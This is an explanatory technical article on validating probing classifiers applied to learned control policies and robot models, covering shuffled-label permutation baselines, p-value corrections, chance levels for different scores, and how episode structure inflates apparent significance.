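# Validating probing classifiers in learned control policies: shuffled-label baselines, held-out environments and probe capacity

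## What a probe on a learned controller measures

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict some property from the internal activations of a neural network whose weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the property well on data it was not fitted to, that is evidence that the activations contain information about the property. The technique began with image classifiers and spread through the study of language models. Researchers now also apply it to learned control policies such as maze-running agents, legged robots and robot arms that follow written instructions. The way controllers produce their data makes a probe's score easy to misread, so interpreting the score requires several checks.

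### Recording a controller and fitting the probe

A controller, or policy, is a trained network that maps observations to actions. Many controllers have a memory. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual notation for a recurrent policy, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, which is the probability of action $a_t$ given the observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that the network updates at every step. Controllers need memory because a single observation is often ambiguous. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, give the example of a legged robot that cannot see the ground. Its joint angles may be nearly the same just before a foot meets flat floor, a stair edge or an uneven foothold, but each requires a different response. The robot can distinguish these cases only from its history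 of movements and contacts.

An episode is one run of the controller from reset to end. An environment is one instance of the world in which episodes run, such as a maze, a house or a stretch of terrain. The representation is the vector of activations read from one layer or memory state.

In a hypothetical example, an agent with a 256-unit recurrent layer has learned to find goals in mazes, and a researcher wants to know whether its hidden state carries the fact "the goal is to the left", relative to the direction the agent is facing.

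1. She freezes the agent's weights and runs 200 episodes of 150 steps each, spread over ten mazes.
2. At every step she saves the hidden state $h_t$ and asks the simulator where the goal is. The label $y_t$ is 1 if the goal lies to the left and 0 if it lies to the right. This gives 30,000 pairs.
3. She sets some of the pairs aside as test data. How she chooses them turns out to matter a great deal.
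4. On the remaining pairs she fits a linear probe, $\hat{y}_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit adjusts the 256 weights in $w$ and the offset $b$. Nothing flows back into the agent.
5. She applies the probe to the test pairs and scores it.

The method is the same for a large robot policy. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They passed successful demonstrations through the model, recorded every layer's activations at every step, and averaged them over the input tokens to get one vector per layer. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the share of the task remaining, $1 - t/T$ at step $t$ of a demonstration of length $T$. This label needs no human annotator.

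### From image classifiers to robot policies

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes with thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each of several layers in trained image networks. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They also made two side remarks that anticipate much of the later debate. The first was that, in an untrained digit-recognition network, the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The second was that a probe with too many input features might fit even random labels, which would make its results meaningless.

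Work on controllers started in 2016, when Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained a linear classifier to read a maze agent's location from its last recurrent layer. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) used a separate decoder for each time step to track how long an agent's memory held an instruction. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) predicted cube size, gravity and other physical parameters from the memory of a robot-hand controller. Working with language models, Hewitt and Liang asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) whether a probe's high score reflects the representation or only that the probe has learned the task by itself.

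Probes are now routine in research on world models, networks that predict how observations will change under a given action. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for instance, reports linear and non-linear probe results for physical quantities alongside its planning results. Robotics researchers have begun to use probes to make decisions. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, found that how accurately they could decode a simulator's true state from a visual encoder correlated with the success of policies built on that encoder. They propose using this decoding accuracy to choose encoders. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their progress probe to flag a failing robot. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, used a probe for eventual success, together with simulated look-ahead, to choose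 among candidate movements of $\pi_{0.5}$, and success on a plate-pushing task rose from 26.7% to 44.3%.

### Scores, and what chance means for each

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. The usual chance figure of $1/k$ for $k$ classes is the right baseline only when the classes are equally common, because otherwise always guessing the most common class scores higher without using the representation. Suppose the maze researcher has 1,000 test steps, with the goal to the left on 620 of them. Answering "left" every time scores 62%. A probe that gets 500 of the 620 left cases and 190 of the 380 right cases scores 69%, which is 19 points better than a coin flip but only 7 points better than always answering "left". Mirowski and colleagues divided their mazes into 50, 77 or 135 locations, so a uniform guess would be right 2%, 1.3% or 0.7% of the time, but if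 the agent lingers in some places, always guessing the most common location would do better.

Balanced accuracy removes the problem by computing accuracy separately for each class and averaging the results. The probe in the example correctly classifies 81% of the left cases and 50% of the right cases, so its balanced accuracy is about 65%. With $k$ classes, a probe that always gives the same answer scores $1/k$, here 50%, no matter how imbalanced the labels are.

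AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the probe's raw output and needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no". It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher output than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 whatever the class frequencies. AUROC can still change with the unit of comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed it both over single time steps and over whole episodes, using the highest alarm score in each episode. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure. They paired states from the same task at the same time step and counted how often the state with the better outcome label also got the higher probe output, which was roughly 92% of the time for $\pi_{0.5}$.

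For continuous quantities such as speed or distance to the goal, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{test}})^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean of the test labels. Scores can also be negative. A probe that finds no signal will predict something near the mean of its training labels. That mean differs a little from the test mean, so the probe scores slightly below zero. When Zhang and colleagues gave a probe only the identity of the task, it scored −0.0009. An overfitted probe can score far lower.

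All these chance values are averages for an uninformative probe. Its score on a single test set can differ from the chance value, and how much it typically differs depends on the number of independent examples in the set.

### Where the label varies

That number depends on the label. "The goal is to the left" can mean that the goal is left of the agent's current heading, which changes from step to step. It can mean that the goal is in the left arm of a T-shaped maze where the simulator places it again at each reset, so the label changes once per episode. Or it can mean that the goal is always in the left half of one particular maze, so the label changes only between environments. Mirowski and colleagues had labels at all three levels in one study. The agent's position changed constantly, the goal moved every episode in the random-goal mazes, and the goal stayed fixed in the static mazes,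 where only the starting point varied.

A label that changes from step to step gives the probe examples of different values within each episode. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement to navigate replicas of real houses. A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with the 50% they gave for random guessing. Agents bump into things and come free again in every house, so a probe cannot get this label right just by recognising the house.

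When a label is set once per episode, such as an instruction or the eventual success of a run, every step in the episode has the same label. Zhang and colleagues had 311,719 rows of data from 1,400 trajectories, about 223 rows per trajectory, so they had only 1,400 examples of success or failure.

Labels set once per environment are scarcer still. In the maze case they would give only ten examples, and a probe could fit them by telling the mazes apart, without any information about goals. The robot-hand study avoided this by sampling fresh values of each physical parameter for its test environments. It also probed the memory at several times. Accuracy was near chance at the start, before the controller had gathered any information about the cube, and rose to over 80% for some parameters, while accuracy for cube mass stayed at 50–60%. The rise from near chance is reassuring, because predicting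 a new cube's size at the first step would point to a leak in the data. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) shows the same pattern for maze layouts, with probe error starting high and falling as the agent explores.

### What changes from a fixed text corpus

Hewitt and Liang predicted parts of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. They used the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection with a standard split into 39,832 training sentences and a separate test set. The sentences are the same whichever model is probed.

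A controller's actions determine what it observes next, so the data used to probe it depend on its behaviour. A better navigator visits fewer dead ends, which changes how common each label is and how hard it is to predict. When two controllers are each probed on their own episodes, their data therefore differ as well as their representations. When Wijmans and colleagues compared a trained agent with an untrained one, they addressed this by moving the untrained network along the trained agent's path.

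Selecting episodes has a similar effect. In *ALER* (2026), a study of agents with memory, a probe for the turn required at a maze junction scored 0.70 on the hidden state, and 0.87 on the same network when fitted and tested only on successful episodes. The network's memory may have been clearer in those episodes, but a probe could also score well by decoding the agent's upcoming turn, since in a successful episode that is usually the required turn.

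Successive steps also resemble each other closely. Pan and colleagues' robot makes 50 decisions a second in 20-second episodes, so each episode yields up to 1,000 representations. If a researcher picks test rows at random from such data, nearly every one has a near-copy in the training set. Pan and colleagues kept training and test environments separate for this part of their study.

Probing studies usually have few distinct environments, especially when someone has to build them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) probes two robot policies for the object named in the instruction. Its real-world data cover six scenes, each with six possible target objects. Simulators that generate mazes or physical parameters automatically can avoid this limit.

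### From the score to the claim

What a probing study usually wants to conclude is that the representation carries the property. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give that phrase an exact form. Let $w$ be the full state of the world, $\alpha$ the function that turns it into observations, $f_1$ the part of the network up to the layer under study, and $\varphi$ the rule that assigns the label. The representation contains the property if there is a readout $g$, from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such that

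$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

in practice approximately. In the maze case $\varphi$ is "is the goal left of the heading?", $g$ is the linear probe, and the input to $f_1$ has to be the whole history of the episode, since the network is recurrent.

The restriction to simple readouts matters here. Alain and Bengio point out that processing never adds information. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information. A hidden state therefore cannot contain more information about the maze than the agent's history does, and a powerful enough probe could often recover whatever the history contained. A simple probe's score shows how accessible the property is to that sort of probe, on that set of episodes.

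The usual argument has four premises, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Premise | How it can fail | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe scores above chance on test data | The quoted chance level is too low, for example because one label dominates | Shuffled-label baseline: the same procedure with the labels randomly permuted |
| The score is not sampling noise | There are many rows but few independent episodes or environments | Permutation test that respects the level at which the label varies |
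| The score is not due to the probe's own learning | The probe memorises which recognisable states go with which label | Control tasks with random but fixed labels; probes of different capacity |
| The score is not due to a nuisance variable | The probe reads elapsed time or the identity of the maze, which happen to go with the label | Held-out-environment split; probes given only the nuisance variable; matched comparisons |

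If all four premises hold, the representation carries the property in a form that a probe of the given capacity can decode. This argument works by elimination, and its fourth premise is the weakest because nobody can list every nuisance variable in advance. Zhang and colleagues checked for nuisance variables more thoroughly than most. On held-out trajectories from familiar tasks, their best probe on $\pi_{0.5}$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.03 for a probe given only the elapsed share of the episode and roughly zero for one given only task identity. However, a random projection, which involves no learned features, reached 0.56.

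That last figure bears on a stronger claim, that the controller came to represent the property through training. Li and colleagues call such a model of the world "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would yield it. To test this, researchers fit the same probe to an untrained controller and to the observations themselves. Whether the controller uses the property when it acts is a separate question, so *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can read a physical parameter from each frozen model and, separately, whether the model's forecasts depend on that parameter.

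## The shuffled-label chance baseline

Before claiming that a probe scores above chance, a researcher needs to know what her procedure would score if the representation contained no information about the label. She can measure this by shuffling the labels at random, leaving the representations unchanged, and repeating the rest of the procedure. Any score she then gets comes from luck or from the procedure itself. The statistical idea goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1935. Golland and Fischl (2003) applied it to classifiers that tell two groups of medical scans apart, where the data had many dimensions but few training examples.

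### The procedure

Take the T-shaped maze, where the simulator picks the goal's arm at random at each reset. The researcher saves one hidden state per episode, at step 50, from 200 episodes. That gives her 200 independent pairs of state and label, 150 for training and 50 for testing. (Successive steps of one episode are not independent, and shuffling them takes more care.)

1. She runs her whole pipeline on the real labels. She scales the 256 units, chooses a regularisation strength, which penalises large weights, by cross-validation within the training set, fits the probe and scores it on the test set. Call the result $s_{\text{obs}}$.
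2. She permutes the 200 labels at random among the 200 episodes. The hidden states and the train-test split stay where they were.
3. She reruns the whole pipeline on the permuted labels, including the scaling and the choice of regularisation strength, and records the score $s_1$.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh permutations until she has $B$ shuffled scores, $s_1, \dots, s_B$.
5. She computes

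$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The mean and spread of the $B$ scores are the shuffled-label baseline, and computing the p-value makes the comparison a permutation test. The controller does not have to run again because its hidden states are already on disk. The probe must be refitted $B$ times, which usually takes little compute if it is linear.

The added 1 stands for the real labelling. If the label is unrelated to the representation, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and $s_{\text{obs}}$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores. The chance that it lands in the top $r$ is $r/(B+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that the formula becomes a plain proportion if the original arrangement counts as one of the permutations.

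With $B$ shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for $B = 20$, 0.0099 for $B = 100$ and 0.001 for $B = 999$. With 20 shuffles, the real score has to exceed all the shuffled scores to get a p-value under 0.05, since a single shuffled score at or above the real one gives $2/21$, or about 0.095.

Leaving out the 1 looks harmless but makes the test invalid, as Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed for genetics, where they had often seen the mistake in print. Let $q$ be the share of shuffled scores that would reach $s_{\text{obs}}$ if the researcher could draw infinitely many. When there is no real effect, $q$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The number $b$ of successes in $B$ shuffles is binomial given $q$, and averaging over $q$ gives

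$$\int_0^1 \binom{B}{b} q^b (1-q)^{B-b}\, dq = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

for every $b$ from 0 to $B$. A researcher who uses $b/B$ as her p-value and rejects at level $\alpha$ will therefore be wrong with probability $(\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(B+1)$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100. The damage grows with the number of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. Someone who probes every layer of a controller for dozens of properties is in a similar position.

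With 1 added to both counts, the formula slightly overestimates the exact p-value, because random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the original labelling. This makes false positives less likely. Two groups of five examples, for instance, have only 252 distinct arrangements, and if none of 100 shuffles reaches the observed score, the exact p-value is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. With 200 episodes the difference is negligible. Using few shuffles reduces statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect), but the test stays valid.

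### The null hypothesis

Write $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the representations and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the labels. The null hypothesis is that, given the representations, every rearrangement of the labels was as probable as the one that occurred:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) = P(y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(n)} \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. It holds if the label is independent of the representation, $P(h, y) = P(h)\,P(y)$, and the pairs are independent draws from one distribution. A small p-value is evidence that at least one of these two assumptions is false. To conclude that the label and the representation are related, the researcher needs a separate reason to believe that the pairs are independent. In the T-maze, that reason is the simulator's random choice of arm.

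*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes permuting the labels as a way to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. The accuracy of an uninformed probe depends on the labels, the size of the test set and each step of the pipeline, and the test's null hypothesis does not set it at 50% or any other figure.

### Why 1/k and the majority rate are not enough

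Suppose the goal is on the left in 62% of the episodes. A strongly regularised probe fitted to shuffled labels finds nothing useful in the hidden state, so it predicts "left" every time and scores 62%. A weakly regularised probe, with 256 weights and only 150 training episodes, fits the noise instead, and its predictions on test episodes are more or less random. If it predicts "left" 62% of the time, its accuracy is $0.62^2 + 0.38^2$, or 53%. The chance level for the same data and kind of probe can therefore be 53% or 62%, depending on the regularisation strength. Comparing the strongly regularised probe with 50% makes it look 12 points better than it is. For the weakly regularised probe, using the majority rate as the baseline can hide a real effect, because a score of 58% on a large test set would be below that rate but still well above anything the shuffled labels produce.

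Balanced accuracy brings both chance levels to 50%, but a probe can still score above 50% by luck. A probe that guesses at random between two equally common classes gets half the test examples right on average, and in a small test set it often gets many more. By the binomial distribution, a probe must get 15 of 20 examples right (75%) before the probability of doing at least that well by guessing drops below 5%. The threshold is 32 for 50 examples (64%), 59 for 100, and 527 for 1,000 (52.7%). Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) made this point about decoding brain signals in *Exceeding Chance Level by Chance*. According to Discover Magazine's *Machine Learning*, they found that three common kinds of classifier exceeded nominal chance by luck more easily as samples shrank, whatever form of cross-validation was used. Combrisson and Jerbi recommend comparing scores with thresholds specific to the sample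 size, and they provide a table of them.

Thresholds of this kind suit a fixed probe and a single test set of independent examples. They are less reliable under cross-validation, because each example is used for testing in one fold and for training in the others, which makes the results from different folds depend on each other. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health give the binomial test for decoding without cross-validation and the permutation test for decoding with it. Cross-validation can also push the centre of the null distribution below nominal chance. For example, a probe that has learned nothing might always predict the more common class in its training set. If there are 20 episodes, ten with the goal on the left and ten on the right, leaving out one "left" episode for testing leaves nine "left" and ten "right" for training, so the probe answers "right"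 and is wrong. The reverse happens when a "right" episode is left out, so the probe scores 0% on balanced data. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, studied below-chance scores of this general sort in small samples with weak effects. A shuffled run reproduces the artefact, because permuting the labels still leaves ten of each, but a comparison with 50% does not account for it.

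Tuning is another reason to rerun the whole procedure for each shuffle. Suppose the researcher uses all 200 episodes to pick the ten hidden units that correlate best with the label, then splits the data and fits a probe on those units. Even if all 256 units are pure noise, some will correlate with the label by accident in both the training and test episodes. With balanced labels, a rough normal approximation gives a test accuracy of about two thirds. If she shuffles the labels before selecting the units, and repeats the selection for each shuffle, the shuffled scores will also be about two thirds, and she will see that her result is no better than chance. If she shuffles only after selecting the units, the shuffled scores will centre on 50% and her result will look highly significant.

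Trying several settings and reporting the best test score has a similar effect. A guessing probe reaches 32 out of 50 about 3% of the time, but the best of ten independent guessing probes does so 28% of the time. Ten settings of one probe are not independent, so the true figure would be between 3% and 28%. Picking the best of several layers raises the same problem. The shuffled runs should also repeat any tuning, even if it uses only the training set. In the 62% example, real labels with a signal in them might favour weak regularisation. Reusing that setting for the shuffled labels would have given a baseline of 53%, whereas retuning on those labels might have led to strong regularisation and a score of 62%.

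### Three procedures that share a name

Researchers use "shuffled labels" for at least three procedures, which have no settled names of their own.

| Procedure | Labels for fitting | Labels for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Permuted | Permuted |
| Training-only shuffle | Permuted | True |
| Scoring swap | True, with no refit | Swapped |

The full shuffle, described above, processes the shuffled labels exactly as the pipeline processed the real ones, so the observed and shuffled scores are comparable in every respect except the one under test.

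A training-only shuffle measures how a probe trained on shuffled labels performs on the true test labels. The average of its scores is often a sensible reference point, but their spread can be badly misleading. Suppose the agent's hidden state represents the goal's location perfectly, as a single number that is +1 when the goal is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The researcher has 75 training episodes of each kind and permutes their labels. If slightly more than half of the +1 states happen to receive the label "left", the probe learns that +1 means "left" and scores 100% on the true test labels. If slightly fewer than half do, it learns the reverse and scores 0%. The shuffled scores average 50%, but about half of them equal the observed score of 100%, so the p-value is near 0.5 despite the perfect representation. A full shuffle also randomizes the test labels, so the shuffled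 scores cluster around 50% and the observed score is clearly higher. Real hidden states have many more dimensions, which reduces the problem, but a strong signal will still widen the spread of a training-only shuffle.

In a scoring swap, the probe and its predictions stay fixed and only the answer key changes. This is tempting when the score comes from balanced pairs, one state with the label and one without, as in Zhang and colleagues' success measure for robot policies. Suppose a probe ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly and the researcher swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half. The expected score is

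$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $a$ is. An excellent probe, a useless one and one that owes its score to a leak between training and test data all drop to 50%, so the drop is no evidence about the probe. The spread of the swapped scores does show how much luck the number of pairs allows, but for independent pairs a binomial calculation gives the same thing without any shuffling.

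The term "shuffled-label control" also appears in experiments that don't measure chance scores. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed language models for concepts such as intention and obligation, and compared decodability with a nominal chance level of 50%. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels, but they used it to obtain a meaningless direction in the hidden state. As a control, they pushed the state along that direction and compared the effect with pushing it along the real probe's direction. Readers who see the term in a methods section therefore have to check which labels were shuffled, whether the probe was retrained, and which results were compared.

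### A score of 0.670 that might be luck

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) shows how wide a null distribution can be. Its data are electrical recordings from human brains (EEG), not from a controller, but controller studies often have the same structure, with many rows of data and labels that belong to a much smaller number of units.

Zare froze several large networks pretrained on EEG recordings and fitted probes to their outputs. One task was to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia. For a network called REVE, Zare averaged each participant's representations into one vector of 38,912 numbers and fitted a logistic probe, using different participants for training and testing. The probe's AUROC was 0.670, which is 0.17 above the nominal chance level of 0.5.

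Zare then permuted the diagnoses among the participants 100 times, keeping the folds fixed and refitting the probe each time. The shuffled scores had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106. The observed score is only about 1.4 standard deviations above that mean, and the p-value is 0.099. Since $0.099 = 10/101$, nine of the 100 shuffled runs must have scored at least as high as the run with the real diagnoses.

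REVE's representation may still encode the diagnosis despite this result, because a test with 59 participants has little power and could have detected only a large effect. The maze researcher's test also has little power. With 50 test episodes, a probe whose true accuracy is 60% would reach the 64% threshold only about one time in three. These shuffles also do not directly test the higher figure of 0.767 that Zare reports for REVE on the same task, since that figure came from a probe that scored individual four-second segments.

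For another network, BIOT, Zare shuffled the diagnoses in the segment-level procedure. BIOT scored 0.687, barely higher than REVE's 0.670, but its null distribution was $0.498 \pm 0.090$ and only one of 100 shuffles matched the real result, so $p = 0.0198$. The two scores come from different units of analysis, and comparing them with each other or with 0.5 would not have shown how differently they compare with their own null distributions.

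Seizure detection gave a much narrower null. The 23 patients each contributed segments recorded during and outside seizures, 9,712 in all, and Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. REVE scored 0.793 against a null of $0.502 \pm 0.010$. The spread is about a tenth of that in the dementia task because thousands of labels can move independently. The narrow spread therefore depends on treating neighbouring segments of one recording as exchangeable, which is questionable for the same reason as it is for neighbouring steps of an episode.

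### Shuffled targets as a unit of error

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) reported each probe's mean absolute error as a percentage of that of a shuffled control. They studied three world models, two of which (DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2) learn a controller together with the model, on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They froze each model and trained small neural networks as probes to predict positions, angles and velocities from its latent vector, the model's internal representation of the current state.

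Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train the control on the true state of the simulator, rather than on anything from a world model. They shuffle only the training targets, then score the control on the original targets in held-out episodes. Because the shuffled targets bear no relation to the inputs, the best the control can learn is to predict a typical value every time. An error of 0% means perfect decoding, and an error of 100% means that a probe does as badly as this control, which should be close to always guessing the average. They use the same control for all the models on a given task and variable, so the percentages share a scale even though the raw errors are in degrees, centimetres or metres per second.

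On this scale, the probes decoded positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3–22%. $R^2$ uses squared errors, so these percentages do not convert to it directly. If the error distributions of the probe and the control have the same shape, an error of 10% corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

A single image of a moving cart and pole does not show how fast they are moving. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider restricted TD-MPC2 and LeWM, the third model, to one image at a time, the probe's error for velocity rose from roughly 10–11% to about 130%. Adding the true velocities to the model's input reduced the error to between 1% and 2%. The probe therefore responds to the presence of velocity information, as it should, but without that information it did considerably worse than the control instead of matching it.

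Overfitting is a likely reason. The probe receives a latent vector of 192 or 512 numbers, in which it can find many accidental patterns, while the control receives only the five numbers that describe the cart and pole. If that is right, 100% is not the chance level for a probe on these latent vectors. A probe that learned nothing real could score 130%, so one that scored 105% might have learned a little. To find the chance level for a representation, a researcher would have to run the full shuffle on it with the same probe and number of inputs. The shared control is a convenient scale for comparing models and is adequate for the large differences in this study. But it is a single reference error with no spread, so it cannot show whether a score just under 100% is better than chance.

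### What rejecting the null leaves open

A small p-value from a full shuffle of exchangeable examples shows that the label and the representation are related in the episodes sampled, but not how strongly. With 10,000 independent, balanced test examples, an accuracy of 51% is enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. In Zare's study, an AUROC of 0.793 for detecting seizures and AUROCs of 0.836 (BIOT) and 0.860 (REVE) for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people all have a p-value of 0.0099, because in each case none of the 100 shuffles reached the observed score.

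The test also doesn't show where the relationship comes from. Zare trained probes to identify which of two datasets a recording belonged to. They reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all five networks, while the shuffled scores averaged between 0.488 and 0.506. The two datasets differed in patients, equipment, processing and mix of diagnoses, and the probes may have relied on any of these differences. In a controller study, a probe could similarly rely on the identity of the maze or the time elapsed. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to such nuisance variables as well as to everything else, so a probe that uses only a nuisance variable can pass the test.

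A probe that beats the shuffled-label baseline may not be detecting anything the network learned in training. BIOT distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836, and none of 100 label shuffles came close. The same network with random weights scored 0.835. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights also predicted the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy. The paper describes effects that are large compared with chance, but not compared with a randomised network, as the harder cases to deal with.

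The shuffled-label baseline also cannot show whether the controller uses the information, because the calculation uses only saved hidden states, labels and a probe, not the agent's actions. If the maze agent's policy ignored all the information about the goal's position in its memory, the shuffled scores and the p-value would be the same.

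## Shuffling labels when the data come in episodes

The T-maze researcher kept one hidden state per episode, which left 149 of every 150 recorded steps unused. If she instead keeps all 30,000 rows and permutes their labels one step at a time, the resulting baseline will be far too easy to beat.

### Why shuffling single steps fails

Each of the 200 episodes has the same label at all 150 steps. Permuting the labels of single steps breaks up these runs and produces a sequence of left and right labels that the simulator could not have generated. The labels are therefore not exchangeable, even if the hidden state contains no information about the goal. Consecutive hidden states are also similar, because a recurrent network computes each one from the one before.

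How much harm single-step shuffling does depends on the train-test split. Picking test rows at random puts steps from the same episode in both the training and test sets. Suppose the hidden states of each episode form a tight cluster, perhaps because the agent's memory retains some information about its starting position. A linear probe with 256 weights can generally fit any assignment of two labels to 200 clusters, so it can score close to 100% just by identifying the episode. After a single-step shuffle, the labels no longer match the clusters, and the probe scores about 50%. The p-value is then as small as the number of shuffles allows, even though the hidden state may contain no information about the goal.

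Splitting by whole episodes closes this leak. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes recurrent policies for the state of a hidden automaton, splits its episodes 70/30 so that none supplies both training and test steps. But the test steps are still not independent of one another. In the T-maze, 50 test episodes of 150 steps each supply 7,500 rows. Suppose the probe's output barely changes within an episode, so that it gets all 150 steps right or all 150 wrong. A probe that guesses would then get 29 or more of the 50 episodes right about one time in six, which gives it an accuracy of at least 58%. Scores from single-step shuffles have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points around 50%, so a chance result of 58% would be about 14 standard deviations above the baseline.

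### How many steps the data are worth

Most cases fall between full independence and all-or-nothing episodes. A standard formula from survey statistics, where people sampled from one household tend to resemble each other, gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of test steps and $m$ is the number in each episode. Score each step 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two steps from the same episode, averaged over all such pairs. The formula follows from the variance of an episode's mean score. If single steps have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $m$ of them has variance

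$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho],$$

which is larger than the value for independent steps by the factor in brackets.

For 40,000 steps in 1,000 episodes of 40 steps, with $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is $1 + 39 \times 0.5 = 20.5$, so the data are equivalent to about 1,950 independent steps. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is then 1.13 points, compared with 0.25 points for 40,000 independent steps. An accuracy of 51% would be four standard errors above chance if the steps were independent, but is less than one above chance after the correction. Recording the same episodes twice as finely hardly helps. If $\rho$ stays the same, the resulting 80,000 steps are equivalent to about 1,975 independent steps, and no number of steps per episode can raise that figure above 2,000. Adding episodes raises it in proportion to their number.

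When the probe's outputs are unrelated to the labels and both classes are equally common, the correlation between the scores at two steps equals the correlation between the labels at those steps times the correlation between the probe's outputs. The problem therefore arises only if both the labels and the outputs are correlated over time. If the simulator redraws the label independently at every step, single-step shuffling is valid however slowly the hidden state changes. If the label is constant within an episode, $\rho$ equals the correlation between the probe's outputs at different steps.

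The formula assumes that the probe is fixed and the episodes are independent. But episodes in the same maze may also resemble each other, which would make the maze a larger cluster. Estimates of $\rho$ from a few episodes are also unreliable, but a permutation scheme that keeps each episode intact doesn't need one.

### Nonsense correlations between slow signals

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they compare brain recordings with behaviour. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called accidental agreement between unrelated, slowly changing series "nonsense correlations". The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

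A more consequential case concerns action values, the rewards an animal expects from each possible action. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent these values. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated a learner that chose repeatedly between two actions, whose reward probabilities changed over four blocks of trials. They regressed the activity of simulated neurons on the learner's two action values and, following common practice, classified a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity was significantly related to exactly one of them.

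They ran this analysis on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks unrelated to the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. When they removed the drift, making trials independent, the rate fell to slightly under 10%. The analysis also classified 36% of real neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons when it matched their activity with action values from the simulation.

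Shuffling a neuron's activity within each block still left too many false positives, because slow drift also links one block to the next. Doubling the number of blocks did not help either. When activity follows a random walk, adding trials can increase the false positive rate, because the significance threshold is set as if each new trial added independent evidence.

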